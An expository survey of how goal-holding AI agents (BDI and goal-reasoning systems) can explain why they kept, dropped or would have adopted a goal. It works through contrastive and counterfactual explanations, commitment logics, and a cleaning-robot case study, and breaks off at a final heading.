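# Explaining what would make an agent keep or switch its goal

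## Questions about keeping and switching goals, and how agents hold goals

An agent, in artificial intelligence, is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of goals. Some agents get one goal from their designers and work on it until they finish. Others hold several goals at once, or form new ones as their surroundings change, and must choose which to pursue. People who use or build such an agent may ask why it acted as it did, why it kept the goal behind that action, and what would have made it switch to another. Work on these questions draws on the philosophy of explanation, logics of belief and intention from around 1990, and explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect.

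*Geração de explicações contrastivas para seleção de objetivos em agentes BDI* (Jasinski, 2022), a master's thesis on how agents can explain their choice of goals, describes a robot that cleans a floor of numbered cells. The robot is sweeping cell (3,4) and also has the goal of mopping cell (3,2), which it is not pursuing. Someone watching could ask a retention question, such as "Why are you still sweeping (3,4), and what would have made you stop?" A retention question asks why the agent kept or dropped a goal it holds or used to hold, and what would have reversed that. The watcher could also ask an adoption question, such as "What would have had to be different for you to mop (3,2)?" An adoption question names one alternative goal and asks what would have to differ for the agent to pursue it. The two questions can have the same answer but often don't, since a flat battery, for example, would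 have stopped the sweeping without starting any mopping.

A belief is anything the agent takes to be true of its world, rightly or wrongly. A goal is a task or state of affairs that the agent may commit to achieving, so sweeping (3,4) and mopping (3,2) are both goals of the robot even though it acts on only one. An intention is a goal the agent has committed to, usually with a plan for reaching it. In these terms, the watcher wants to know why one of the robot's goals became an intention and the other did not.

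### Asking why, and asking what if

People who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) draws on a survey of more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Perhaps the most important finding, according to the paper, is that people ask "Why P rather than Q?", not "Why P?", and often leave the listener to work out Q. They ask when something surprises them, and Q is what they had expected. P is usually called the fact, and Q, the alternative with which the actual decision is compared, is called the foil. For the person watching the robot, sweeping is the fact and mopping is the foil.

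A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" and gives only the reasons that separate the two, which keeps it short. Jasinski gives the example of a barn fire. People explain it by mentioning the short circuit and the inflammable material beside it, but not the oxygen, because barns that do not burn have oxygen too. Similarly, if sweeping and mopping both need a charged battery, the robot should leave out the charge when it explains why it chose one over the other. Jasinski also cautions that systems in the literature that accept "rather than" questions may still answer with a plain list of causes instead of a contrastive explanation.

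A counterfactual explanation instead describes changed conditions under which the agent would have chosen the foil rather than what it actually chose. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, distinguishes contrastive questions from counterfactual ones. A contrastive question asks why the agent did what it did, compared with a possible alternative, while a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something the agent did not do. McAreavey and Liu (2023), however, treat the two terms as synonyms, as shown by their title, *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*.

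Winikoff's usage seems more useful here because contrastive and counterfactual explanations can differ in content. Suppose the contrastive explanation is that the robot swept because it ranked sweeping above mopping. An order from the owner to mop at once might also have changed the decision, but the absence of that order was not among the robot's reasons for sweeping. And even with a true list of the reasons why the robot swept rather than mopped, the watcher may not know how many of them would have had to change to reverse the decision. An adoption question therefore calls only for a counterfactual explanation, while a retention question calls for a contrastive explanation in its first half ("why did you keep this goal?") and a counterfactual one in its second ("what would have reversed that?").

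It is uncertain how often people would ask an agent such questions. Jasinski cites a 2009 study in which Haynes, Cohen and Ritter recorded what users asked an intelligent agent. About 58% of requests were for plain information about what something was or what state it was in, 19% were about causes and effects, 12% were about how to achieve something, and 11% were about the purpose behind a design or action. Jasinski places contrastive questions about goals somewhere between the second and third of these groups, which would make them a minority of requests, at least among the users in that study.

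### The goal as input and the goal as outcome

Two questions about goals sound alike but need quite different computations. In "With another goal, how would you have acted?", the questioner supplies a goal the agent does not have as an input and wants to know what behaviour would follow. In "What would have given you another goal?", the goal is the outcome, and the questioner wants to know what could have led to it. Retention and adoption questions are of the second kind.

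The notation of automated planning makes the difference precise. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes most planning research as starting from an initial state *i*, a goal state *g* and a model of the available actions, and looking for a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from *i* to *g*. The agent cannot change *g*. To find out how it would have acted with another goal *g\**, one replaces *g* with *g\** and runs the planner again. The robot might reply that it would have fetched the mop and driven to (3,2). That reply could be correct without telling the watcher how the robot might have come to adopt *g\**.

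Answering the second question requires a model in which a process produces goals. Aha uses Michael Cox's function β(*s*, *g*) → *g′*, which takes the current state *s* and the current goal *g* and returns a goal *g′*, which may be the old one or a new one. To answer an adoption question, one fixes the resulting goal *g\** and works backwards to find a state *s\** such that β(*s\**, *g*) = *g\**. To answer a retention question about a goal the agent kept, one looks for a state *s\** in which β(*s\**, *g*) differs from *g*, whatever the new goal may be. This condition is weaker, which is why a flat battery can satisfy it. Because β may return the same goal in many states, working backwards tends to produce many answers. This is why there is interest in a minimal change, which is the smallest change, by a stated measure, that flips the decision.

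Cox's function belongs to a research area called goal reasoning. Aha uses the term for an agent's ongoing deliberation about its own goals, during which it may replace one goal with another. Aha is interested in environments too rich for designers to write down in advance which goal to pursue in every situation. For example, an unmanned underwater vehicle can be out of touch with its operators for weeks, its sonar gives it a poor picture of its surroundings, and it may run into fishing nets, mines or currents that nobody planned for. If designers could write a complete table of situations and goals, the agent would only have to look up its goal, and one could answer an adoption question by searching the table for entries with the right goal.

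Aha's group began with a model called goal-driven autonomy, in which the agent arrives at new goals in four steps:

1. It compares what it observes after an action with what its plan led it to expect.
2. If the two disagree, it looks for an explanation of the discrepancy.
3. From the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state it formulates a goal.
4. It adds this goal to those already pending and picks the next one to pursue.

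A hypothetical change can occur at any of these steps. If the observation had matched the expectation, the agent would not have formulated a new goal. If the agent had explained the surprise differently, it might have formulated a different goal. If it had formulated the same new goal but had a different set of goals pending, it might have left the new one waiting. An answer that mentions only a changed observation can therefore leave out the step that determined the decision.

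Other agents and people can also change an agent's goals. *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) models this with a scheme from family therapy. Fred would like to play cards or watch a film, and Barney proposes the film or tea in the garden. Cards are only on Fred's list, tea is only on Barney's, the film is on both, and going out is on neither. A "relational style" determines which of these four groups remain after the conversation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 styles. What would make Fred want tea depends on his style. If he takes over the other's wishes, Barney's proposal is enough. If he always keeps to his original list, nothing Barney proposes could do it. If he has the contrary style that accepts only what nobody has suggested, Barney's proposal rules tea out. The situation is the same each time and only the function from situations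 to goals differs, so knowing the situation isn't enough to work out what would make an agent adopt a goal.

### Three contrasts, applied to goals

In 2002, the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguished three forms of contrastive question, each with a matching form of answer. Jasinski adapts all three to goals. The adaptation requires a property that a goal can have or lack, and Jasinski uses goal status, which is how far a goal has advanced from being considered to being carried out. The two statuses needed here are active, meaning the agent wants the goal, and executive, meaning the agent is ready to act on it.

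A property contrast is a question about why an object has one property rather than another. For the robot, an example is "Why is mopping (3,2) active, instead of executive?" The answer lists properties that the goal lacks and that would have guaranteed the other status. It therefore contains a counterfactual, that with those properties the goal would have advanced. This form fits an adoption question best, although the list doesn't have to be as short as possible.

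The object contrast compares two goals, as in "Why is sweeping (3,4) executive, but mopping (3,2) active?" The answer gives properties that the sweeping goal has and the mopping goal does not. The question is natural because someone watching sees the robot doing one job and not the other. But the answer is a less reliable guide to what would change the decision. For example, the robot may have a working broom and no working mop, which is a real difference between the goals, but it might still put sweeping first if it had a new mop.

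The time contrast compares the same object at two different moments. One of Jasinski's examples is the goal of replacing the mop, which was not executive at time 2 but was at time 6. The answer gives properties that were present in the interval before one moment and absent in the interval before the other. This suits retention questions about goals the agent has dropped or taken up again. Both situations actually happened, so nobody can object that the comparison is far-fetched. But several things may have changed between the two moments, and one needs the agent's rules as well as the record to tell which of them mattered.

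Van Bouwel and Weber tie the forms to different motives. Someone may ask for a property contrast to learn how to bring the thing closer to an ideal, or compare objects or times in order to remove an observed difference. They do not regard their list as complete, and Jasinski adds a fourth form that varies both the object and the time, as in "Why was one waste-disposal goal executive at time 9 when another had only reached an intermediate status at time 3?" Questions about plans can also be recast as contrasts between goals. For example, "Why did you pursue this goal by plan 1 rather than plan 2?" becomes a comparison of two goals, the first with plan 1 attached and the second with plan 2.

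### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known design for agents that hold goals explicitly is the belief-desire-intention model, or BDI. In Rao and Georgeff (1995), beliefs represent the agent's information, desires its motivation, and intentions the results of its deliberation. Jasinski reproduces the control loop from that work. In each cycle the agent generates options from recent events, deliberates and selects some of them, adds these to its intentions, executes one action and takes in whatever has happened meanwhile. In the last two steps, which serve only to remove goals, it drops the desires and intentions it has satisfied and then those that have become impossible.

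The lecture slides *Intentionality*, which follow the philosopher Michael Bratman, list three problems with acting directly on desires, without intentions. Desires may conflict, as when a person wants to marry Ann and also wants to marry Beth. They may be unrealistic. And an agent with limited resources cannot replan every time the world changes. On this account, intentions are steadier, and an agent gives one up only when it believes the intention is satisfied, impossible, or superfluous because the agent has already achieved the larger aim it served.

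Authors define "goal" differently. Jasinski counts both desires and intentions as goals, which is close to how the term is used here. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, reserve "goal" for desires that the agent has chosen, that are consistent with one another and that it believes it can achieve. By their definition, someone could desire to marry Ann and also desire to marry Beth, but could not have both as goals.

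### Rules for letting a goal go

Steadiness needs a limit, or the robot would sweep a clean floor for ever. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned this into a method: they specify how an agent is committed to its goals by stating the conditions under which it can drop them. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised definition:

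PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL[ BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q) ] GOAL(x, ◇p)

Here x is the agent, p is the state it wants to bring about, and q is its reason for wanting it. ◇p means that p is true at some point in the future, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. The formula means that the agent believes p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that its reason no longer holds. For example, if p is "cell (3,4) is swept" and q is "visitors are coming", the robot keeps its goal until it believes that the cell is swept, that the cell will never be swept, or that no visitors are coming.

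The bracket after UNTIL answers a retention question, "What would have made you stop?", with a list of counterfactuals. The agent would have stopped if it had come to believe any one of three things, and the answer takes this form whatever the goal or the reason for it. Because all three conditions are beliefs, the robot carries on if visitors cancel and nobody tells it. A reply that cites the cancellation is therefore incomplete unless the robot would have heard about it.

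The three conditions are not equally strong, however. UNTIL guarantees only that the goal lasts at least until one of them is met. Levesque and colleagues assume that a rational agent must abandon a goal once it believes the goal achieved or impossible, so in those two cases the robot can truthfully say "I would have stopped." When the reason for a goal lapses, the agent may drop the goal but doesn't have to, so the robot can say at most "I would have been free to stop." If the robot has already dropped the goal, it can say "I would still be sweeping if I had not come to believe the cell swept" only if no other condition was met at the same time. If it also believed that the visitors had cancelled, it might have dropped the goal even without believing the cell swept.

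The definition specifies when an agent may drop a goal but not which goal replaces it, so it helps with questions about keeping goals but is almost no help with questions about adopting them. There is one exception in Levesque and colleagues' work on agents that act together, where the condition that ends one goal also determines the next. Suppose two drivers travel in convoy, with A leading until B knows the way home. If B privately recognises the road, B's goal is achieved, and an agent acting alone could turn off. A jointly committed driver cannot, because A might misread the turn. Under the theory, B instead becomes committed to making it mutually known that B knows the way, for instance by signalling.

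Rao and Georgeff gave the same idea a scale. They describe three kinds of agent, which differ only in what ends an intention. A blindly committed agent maintains an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also lets go when it no longer believes that achievement is an option. An open-minded agent lets go when it believes it has succeeded or when the intended result is no longer among its goals. All three follow one formula, in which "inevitable" means on every future course of events, "optional" means on at least one, and U is "until":

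INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ⊃ inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U R )

The release condition R is BEL(φ) for the blind agent, BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) for the single-minded agent, and BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) for the open-minded agent. If a robot of each type were asked what would have stopped the sweeping, its R would be the outline of its answer.

An agent can drop a persistent goal as impossible only when it believes that p will never come true. A single-minded agent can drop its goal once it stops believing that success is possible, so doubt alone can be enough. Rao and Georgeff nevertheless match their strategies to Cohen and Levesque's earlier theory. "Fanatical" commitment, which doesn't let an agent drop a goal because the reason for it has lapsed, corresponds to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true. "Relativized" commitment, which does allow this, corresponds to an open-minded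 agent whose beliefs are true. Rao and Georgeff also mention a mixed type that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means, so it can change its goals but is unwilling to reconsider a method once it has chosen one.

The blind agent cannot go on sweeping while believing the job is hopeless. Other axioms in the same system require an agent to have as a goal whatever it intends, and to believe its goals are achievable. Together with blind commitment, these imply that the agent keeps believing it can succeed until it believes it has succeeded, even if the evidence shows otherwise. The question "What would you have done if you had realised that you could not finish?" therefore describes a situation this agent cannot be in.

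Open-minded commitment has a different shortcoming as a source of explanations. Such an agent can truthfully say "I stopped intending it because it was no longer my goal", but this doesn't tell the watcher what changed the goal. Ranking goals is one way to explain more. De Giacomo and Lespérance build on a framework in which every goal has a priority level, with 0 the highest. The agent works down from level 0, accepting each goal that is consistent with what it knows and with the goals accepted so far, and skipping any that isn't. Suppose the robot ranks sweeping (3,4) by noon at level 0, mopping (3,2) by noon at level 1 and being at its charger by one o'clock at level 2, and there is time for only one of the cleaning jobs before noon. It accepts sweeping, skips mopping and accepts charging. The procedure answers the adoption question by showing that the robot would have chosen to mop if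 it had known of more time before noon, or if the first two levels had been swapped.

The explanation also depends on what happens to the skipped goal. In Khan and Lespérance's *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, a goal that conflicts with a higher-priority one becomes inactive but is not deleted. In Shapiro and Brewka's *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (2007), the agent drops goals it believes are impossible, but may readopt them if it later concludes that it was wrong. In both cases, a change after the decision can reverse it. If a dropped goal is gone for good, only a change before the drop can make the agent keep it. An answer should therefore specify whether it means a change before or after the decision.

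All of this applies to goals that have an end, but some goals do not. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* points out that an agent retains a maintenance goal, such as keeping a floor clean, even while the desired condition holds, and that it may never drop such a goal. The agent therefore cannot give "Because I had achieved it" as an answer.

### Four statuses between wanting and doing

In the plain BDI model, a desire becomes an intention in a single step, and the model describes many different failures of that step in the same way. *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (Castelfranchi and Paglieri, 2007) aims to explain how an intention forms as well as what it is, and it divides the step into four stages. Each stage tests the goal against a certain kind of belief, and a goal that passes gains a new status. The beliefs in the table come from Jasinski's summary and from slides on the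 model by Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006); the last column applies the scheme to a mopping goal.

| Stage | Status gained | Beliefs that support the goal | Beliefs that block it | A change that would let mopping through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Active | There is a motive for it | – | The robot comes to believe the cell is dirty |
| Evaluation | Pursuable | None needed | It is impossible, already satisfied, or will come about by itself | The robot stops believing the cell is out of reach |
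| Deliberation | Chosen | It is urgent or valuable | It is incompatible with another goal, or costs too much | The robot comes to believe mopping is more urgent than sweeping |
| Checking | Executive | Some action or plan would achieve it | Conditions or skills are missing | The robot comes to believe there is water in its tank |

A goal is "sleeping", a mere possibility, until it is activated. An active goal is roughly a desire. A goal must be chosen to be an intention directed at the future, and executive to be an intention directed at the present. An impediment is a belief that stops a goal from advancing or makes it fall back.

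The change in belief needed to advance a goal depends on the goal's stage. A goal passes evaluation unless the agent holds a belief against it, so advancing a goal stuck there means removing a belief. At activation and checking, a goal stays where it is without a motive or a plan, so the change has to add a belief the agent lacks. In deliberation, the agent compares the goal with others, so a change in the robot's beliefs about sweeping can advance mopping even if its beliefs about mopping stay the same.

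Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues formalised the model in *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, and they argue that its finer division of goal statuses gives a good basis for richer explanations. They prove that an argument from beliefs supports every change of status, and that the agent stores the path by which each goal reached its current status. Both results concern the agent's record, so they don't establish whether people find four statuses more helpful than two, which is an empirical question.

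Their version also covers how a goal can lose its status or be cancelled. This can happen because its motive has gone, it has become impossible, it now conflicts with a goal the agent prefers, or it has used up the maximum number of reasoning cycles. The first three causes correspond to the familiar kind of retention answer, in which a different belief would have saved the goal. A goal that has run out of cycles needed more time or a higher limit, and no change to the agent's beliefs about the floor, the mop or the visitors would have saved it.

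The robot's mopping goal has stopped at active, so it has failed at evaluation and has yet to go through deliberation and checking. Removing the belief that blocks it now would make it pursuable. In deliberation, the robot would then have to choose between mopping and sweeping, and it might choose sweeping. If it chose mopping, it would still need a plan and the conditions for carrying that plan out. "Why is it not pursuable?" can therefore have a much shorter answer than "What would have made you do it?" The first answer needs to give only the impediment at the current stage, while the second must cover every impediment between the goal's present status and action, including those at stages the goal has not reached.

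## Deriving the answer from an agent's rules and beliefs

An agent whose rules connect its beliefs to its goals, and which logs changes in both, already has most of what it needs to answer questions about its goals. Jasinski's method first collects every belief or preference that bears on the question, then looks for the smallest sets of these that can serve as an explanation. *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents* (Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2023) describes a version for property contrasts only, which ask why a goal has one status rather than another. This version stops at identifying the set of beliefs from which one could build the explanation.

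### What the developer supplies

The method works from records after the decision, and the agent's developer has to supply four things:

- An execution log, with one entry per reasoning cycle. Each entry lists the goals that changed status in that cycle and the beliefs that the agent added or removed.
- A causal function, which takes a goal or belief and returns everything in the agent's rules that could bring it about. Each result, called a cause, pairs the goal or belief with the conditions it needs. The function returns causes even when their conditions don't hold, because a missing condition may be the answer.
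- A preference function, which compares two goals at a given cycle and returns 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the agent prefers one, neither or the other.
- A conflict function, which returns "true" if the agent cannot pursue two given goals together.

The rule "if there is liquid dirt in a cell, mop that cell" becomes a cause with mopping as its result and liquid dirt as its only condition. A plan also becomes a cause, with its preconditions as the conditions, but this assumes that none of its actions fails.

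To explain a past decision, the method first rebuilds the agent's beliefs at the time by starting from its initial beliefs and replaying the logged additions and removals in order. In each cycle the agent deliberates before it updates its beliefs, so the replay for a decision in cycle *i* has to stop after cycle *i* − 1. For example, the cleaning robot's battery was at 35 when it decided in cycle 2 to sweep cell (3,4), and the sweeping ran it down to 5. If the replay included cycle 2, it would put the battery at 5, which is too low to sweep.

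The expanded knowledge base, KB⁺, contains the rebuilt beliefs and everything that follows from them by the agent's rules. Explanations mention only basic beliefs, which the agent holds without deriving them from others. Jasinski's reason is that a user who learns that the robot believes its path is blocked can move the obstacle without knowing anything about how agents work.

### Three filters and four formulas

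The method has three filters, one for each way that beliefs and preferences can affect a goal's progress. One finds beliefs that support the goal, and another finds beliefs that impede it. The preference filter handles conflicting goals and applies only when no belief impedes the goal. In the model with four goal statuses, activation and checking use supporting beliefs, evaluation uses impediments, and deliberation uses preferences. A plain BDI agent may need all three filters in a single step. If the agent has beliefs both for and against a goal, Jasinski suggests giving priority to the impediments, so that the agent avoids goals with obstacles it may not know how to overcome.

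Four formulas cover the two filters that deal with beliefs:

| Question | Answer from supporting beliefs | Answer from impediments |
|---|---|---|
| Why did goal g not advance? | RC = c_pre(causes(g)) − KB⁺ | RC = d_pre(causes(¬g)) ∩ KB⁺ |
| Why did goal g not fall back? | RC = d_pre(causes(g)) ∩ KB⁺ | RC = c_pre(causes(¬g)) − KB⁺ |

RC stands for "related conditions", the set that the formula returns. The expression causes(g) gives the causes that support the goal, and causes(¬g) gives those that impede it. Both c_pre and d_pre trace causes back to basic beliefs. A cause takes effect only if all its conditions hold, so c_pre joins the beliefs behind each cause with "and" and returns one formula per cause. A single false condition disables a cause, so d_pre puts the beliefs behind all the causes into one list. "− KB⁺" removes whatever the agent believed, and "∩ KB⁺" removes everything else.

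If a goal did not advance, the formulas therefore give the support it lacked or the impediments it faced. If it did not fall back, they give the support it had or the impediments that were absent. In cycle 5, for example, the robot was resting, and sweeping cell (4,2) was not an active goal. Only solid dirt in the cell supports this goal. The robot did not believe at the time that there was any, so subtracting KB⁺ leaves "solid dirt at (4,2)", and the robot can reply that it did not know of any dirt there.

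Some questions skip a status, as in "Why is mopping active instead of executive?" The method then replaces the more advanced status (executive) with the one directly after the less advanced status (pursuable). This finds only what currently keeps the goal from reaching the next status, so answering an adoption question would require repeating the calculation for each later stage.

The preference filter runs a fixed list of tests in order and returns a statement for the first that succeeds. If a goal did not advance, the filter tests whether it conflicts with the most preferred goal, and then whether the agent preferred the set of goals it selected to the set it could have pursued along with this one. The filter uses separate tests to compare two times. For example, the robot recharged and left its dirt container full in cycle 3, but emptied the container in cycle 9. The method explains the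 difference by stating that some goals incompatible with emptying the container were absent in cycle 9. The absent goal was an urgent recharge.

After the filters, a second procedure removes redundancy, with the aim of following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires, and no more. It builds a graph that links each condition in RC to every event it helps to explain, where an event is a goal reaching a certain status. A set of conditions is a possible explanation if every event has a link to at least one of them. It is minimal if removing any condition would leave some event without a link. The algorithm starts with the event that has the fewest links, tries each condition linked to it in a separate branch, and skips events linked to a condition it has already chosen. Jasinski's questions involve at most two events, so the search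 stays small.

### The cleaning robot at cycle 2

Jasinski's robot has the following rules, with its most preferred goal at the top. "Cargo" is the dirt in its container.

| Goal | Belief that activates it | Beliefs that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a part | The part is broken | No replacement is available |
| Mop a cell | The cell has liquid dirt | Battery below 40; cargo of 80 or more; mop broken |
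| Sweep a cell | The cell has solid dirt | Battery below 30; cargo of 90 or more |
| Recharge urgently | Battery below 15 | – |
| Empty the container | Cargo of 0.1 or more | – |
| Recharge | Battery below 80 | – |
| Rest | None needed | – |

All the goals conflict with one another, because each requires the robot to be in a particular place. The robot starts with its battery at 75 and its cargo at 65, and it knows of liquid dirt in cells (2,2) and (3,2) and solid dirt in (3,4). In cycle 1 it mops (2,2), and the log for that cycle records a battery of 35, a cargo of 85 and a broken mop. Replaying this entry gives the beliefs behind the robot's decision in cycle 2 to sweep (3,4) instead of mopping (3,2).

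To find out why mopping did not advance, the method looks up the causes against it. There are three, and each has two conditions:

- battery below 40, and liquid dirt at (3,2)
- cargo of 80 or more, and liquid dirt at (3,2)
- mop broken, and liquid dirt at (3,2)

From these, d_pre lists four beliefs: the low battery, the large cargo, the broken mop and the liquid dirt. The robot held all four, so all four remain after the intersection with KB⁺. The robot has stored its battery level as 35, and none of its listed rules contains the arithmetic needed to derive "below 40" from that, so the implementation has to build it in. There is only one event to explain, so each belief covers it alone, and the method returns four possible explanations of one belief each. Jasinski discounts the liquid dirt as not significant, which leaves three.

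Each of the three is a true reason mopping did not advance, but removing just one would not have made the robot mop. If the robot answers "Because my battery was below 40" and its owner charges it, the large cargo and the broken mop still block the goal. These explanations are minimal only in that they contain nothing redundant, whereas a minimal change has to flip the decision. The problem arises because the list in d_pre no longer shows which cause each belief belongs to. Elsewhere in the thesis, Jasinski correctly states that to disable the causes against a goal, at least one belief in each active cause must become false.

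For the robot, this means picking at least one belief from each of the three pairs above. To do this without including an unnecessary belief, we can pick either the battery, the cargo and the mop, or the liquid dirt alone, since it occurs in all three pairs. A search for the smallest change would choose the liquid dirt. That result would be useless, because the liquid dirt is also the robot's only reason to mop, so without that belief nothing blocks the goal but the goal is no longer active. Jasinski explains that the blocking rules include the liquid dirt condition so that they don't fire when there is no goal to block, and presents this as an example of a design choice that makes an agent more efficient but its explanations more confusing.

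To mop, the robot therefore needed a battery of at least 40, a cargo below 80 and a working mop. It would then have chosen mopping over sweeping, because it prefers mopping, and would have gone ahead if its plan's preconditions, which the case study does not specify, had also held. A spare mop in the workshop would not have substituted for a working one. Under the rules above, the spare would have unblocked the goal of replacing the mop, which the robot prefers to all others, so the robot would have replaced the mop first.

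The formula c_pre(causes(¬g)) − KB⁺ explains why the sweeping goal did not fall back. It returns "battery below 30 and solid dirt at (3,4)" and "cargo of 90 or more and solid dirt at (3,4)". The robot already believed that the dirt was there, so either five more units of cargo or a battery just over five units lower would have ended the sweeping. In either case, the robot would have gone to empty its container rather than start mopping. These conditions cover only the impediments that could have arisen at evaluation. Sweeping would also have ended if the robot had stopped believing the dirt was there or if a goal it preferred had become available.

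The two results differ because a single impediment can block a goal, so an agent can adopt the goal only when all its impediments are absent. Mopping, for example, is blocked by any one of three beliefs. Supporting beliefs work the opposite way, since one is enough to activate a goal and the goal lapses only when all of them are gone. For example, a robot with its battery at 10 has two rules in favour of recharging, and raising the battery to 20 disables only one of them, so the robot still has a reason to recharge.

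For the object contrast "Why is sweeping executive, but mopping active?", the method keeps a condition only if the rules for both goals contain conditions of that kind. It returns the battery and the cargo as alternative explanations but leaves out the broken mop, because no sweeping rule has a condition about a mop. Jasinski notes this omission and says that the property contrast preserves the information. An owner who relied on the object contrast could charge the robot and empty its container, but the robot still would not mop.

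### Limits of the method

Answers about preferences rank goals but don't show how far apart they are. If the robot had chosen sweeping over mopping on preference alone, it could report that it preferred sweeping, but not how much more urgent mopping would have had to be to be chosen instead. Some of these answers are also circular. For agents with no preferences of their own, including those that pick goals at random, Jasinski has the developer declare every selected goal preferred to every unselected one. Saying that such an agent chose a goal because it preferred it therefore only restates that it chose the goal.

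The other answers are only as faithful as the log and the developer's functions, since the method never inspects the process that made the decision. Jasinski gives an example of two programs in AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents, that both make a robot clean cell (3,4). In the first, the belief that the cell has solid dirt triggers the goal, while in the second, the robot has the goal from the start, as if someone had sent it a message. The robots behave alike, but the method can trace the goal to a motivating belief only in the first program. Jasinski warns developers against filling the gap with a plausible motive, because this would add relations that the agent did not use and could mislead people about how the agent works.

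The method doesn't choose among the possible explanations or put the chosen one into words. It also doesn't generate hypothetical scenarios. The formulas list beliefs that would have to differ, but Jasinski leaves the problem of efficiently producing the whole changed situation without rerunning the agent to future work.

The evidence is a case study of five questions about one robot. It shows that the calculations can be done, but not how often the answers are correct or whether people find them useful. One of the five, the comparison of sweeping and mopping, departs from the method's definitions. Those definitions keep only formulas whose terms all occur on both sides, and every formula against mopping mentions liquid dirt, so the comparison would return nothing if it followed them. Getting Jasinski's result requires dropping the liquid dirt first.

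### Explaining the choice with arguments

When goals compete, an approach based on formal argumentation gives more detail than Jasinski's preference filter. Morveli-Espinoza, Tacla and Jasinski (2020), in *An Argumentation-based Approach for Explaining Goal Selection in Intelligent Agents*, represent each plan as an argument for the goal it would achieve. Two arguments attack each other if the agent should not carry out both plans, and there are three possible grounds for this:

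- The plans are inconsistent with each other, which the paper calls terminal incompatibility.
- Together they need more of some resource than the agent has.
- They achieve the same goal, so that doing both would be superfluous.

One goal attacks another if every plan for one conflicts with every plan for the other. Each goal has a preference value, above 0 and at most 1, and an attack succeeds only if the attacking goal has the higher value. The agent then adopts the conflict-free set of goals with the highest total preference.

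In the paper's example, a robot called Bob has detected dirt in cell (5,5) and a defect in itself. Bob has 90 units of battery. Cleaning the cell takes 70 units if Bob picks up the dirt and 60 if Bob mops. Getting fixed takes 30 units if Bob goes to the workshop and none if the mechanic comes to Bob. Picking up the dirt and going to the workshop would take 100 units, more than Bob has, so these plans conflict. Bob can still clean the cell if the mechanic comes. Of 14 conflict-free sets, the one with the highest total contains cleaning the cell, mopping it and getting fixed.

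Knowing the kind of conflict helps to work out what would resolve it. Ten more units of battery would give Bob enough to both pick up the dirt and go to the workshop. However, the paper also lists these two plans as terminally incompatible, so he still could not do both. Every conflict between the plans must be removed before they become compatible, just as all three impediments to mopping must be removed.

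The approach explains why the agent pursued a goal or why it did not. In their later formalisation of the four-status model, Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues offer complete and partial explanations. A complete explanation contains all the arguments for and against a change of status, while a partial one contains only a set of acceptable arguments that don't conflict with one another. The partial explanation is easier to read, but the complete one is a better starting point for a counterfactual because it includes rejected arguments that might have been accepted under other conditions. Neither contains a hypothetical change, so answering an adoption question would require removing beliefs or altering preference values and then working out again which goals the agent would adopt.

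### Storing the conditions in advance

When an agent forms a goal, it can also store the conditions for dropping that goal. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) does this with goal monitors, which it tests on Steve, an agent that collects wood in the video game Minecraft. When Steve's health drops unexpectedly, a program called DiscoverHistory searches for events that could explain the drop. A skeleton archer may have shot Steve, or Steve may have set off an arrow trap. Each explanation assumes something Steve has not observed, either a skeleton or a trap in an adjacent cell. Steve forms a goal for each possibility, ranks the goals, for instance by how likely the explanations are, and pursues the highest-ranked one.

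A monitor is a triple (p′, gₐ, g), where p′ is the assumed fact, gₐ is the general goal of dealing with whatever caused the surprise, and g is the goal that depends on p′. The agent switches to g if it comes to believe p′, and drops g if it comes to believe p′ is false. If the dropped goal was its current one, the agent moves on to the next goal under gₐ, or abandons gₐ if none is left.

The monitors therefore contain the answers to both kinds of question. If asked what would have ended the pursuit of the skeleton, Steve could reply "Finding that there was no skeleton next to me," and if asked what would have led to disarming a trap, "Seeing one." Such answers have an advantage over a reconstruction because they state the condition that the program actually checks when it decides whether to switch. They are short because each switch depends on a single belief. By contrast, a monitor for the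 cleaning robot's mopping goal would need a condition that combined the battery, the cargo and the mop.

Dannenhauer and colleagues tested whether monitors help the agent collect wood, but did not test them as explanations. They compared three agents on a 10 × 10 grid with seven trees, five skeletons and up to six traps, using 50 random problems at each of four difficulty levels. One agent had monitors, another could explain surprises but had no monitors, and the third followed a plan made beforehand, ignoring both skeletons and traps. Without traps, the two agents that could explain surprises did about equally well, because their first guess, a skeleton, was right. With more traps, the agent with monitors did better because it switched its goal to the trap, while the agent without monitors kept looking for a skeleton until the agent died. With six traps, the agent without monitors did slightly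 worse than the one following a fixed plan. The results show that the stored conditions change which goal the agent pursues, and that this can improve its performance.

Monitors cover only goals that the agent has already formed. If someone asked what would have made Steve build a shelter, there would be no stored condition for that goal, so the answer would have to come from the agent's rules. An earlier type, the operator-based monitor, also covers only goals already formed, and checks whether the preconditions of the rule that produced a goal still hold. For the cleaning robot's sweeping goal, this monitor would store the solid dirt at (3,4), but not the limits on battery and cargo, because these belong to other rules.

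### When the agent refuses a goal

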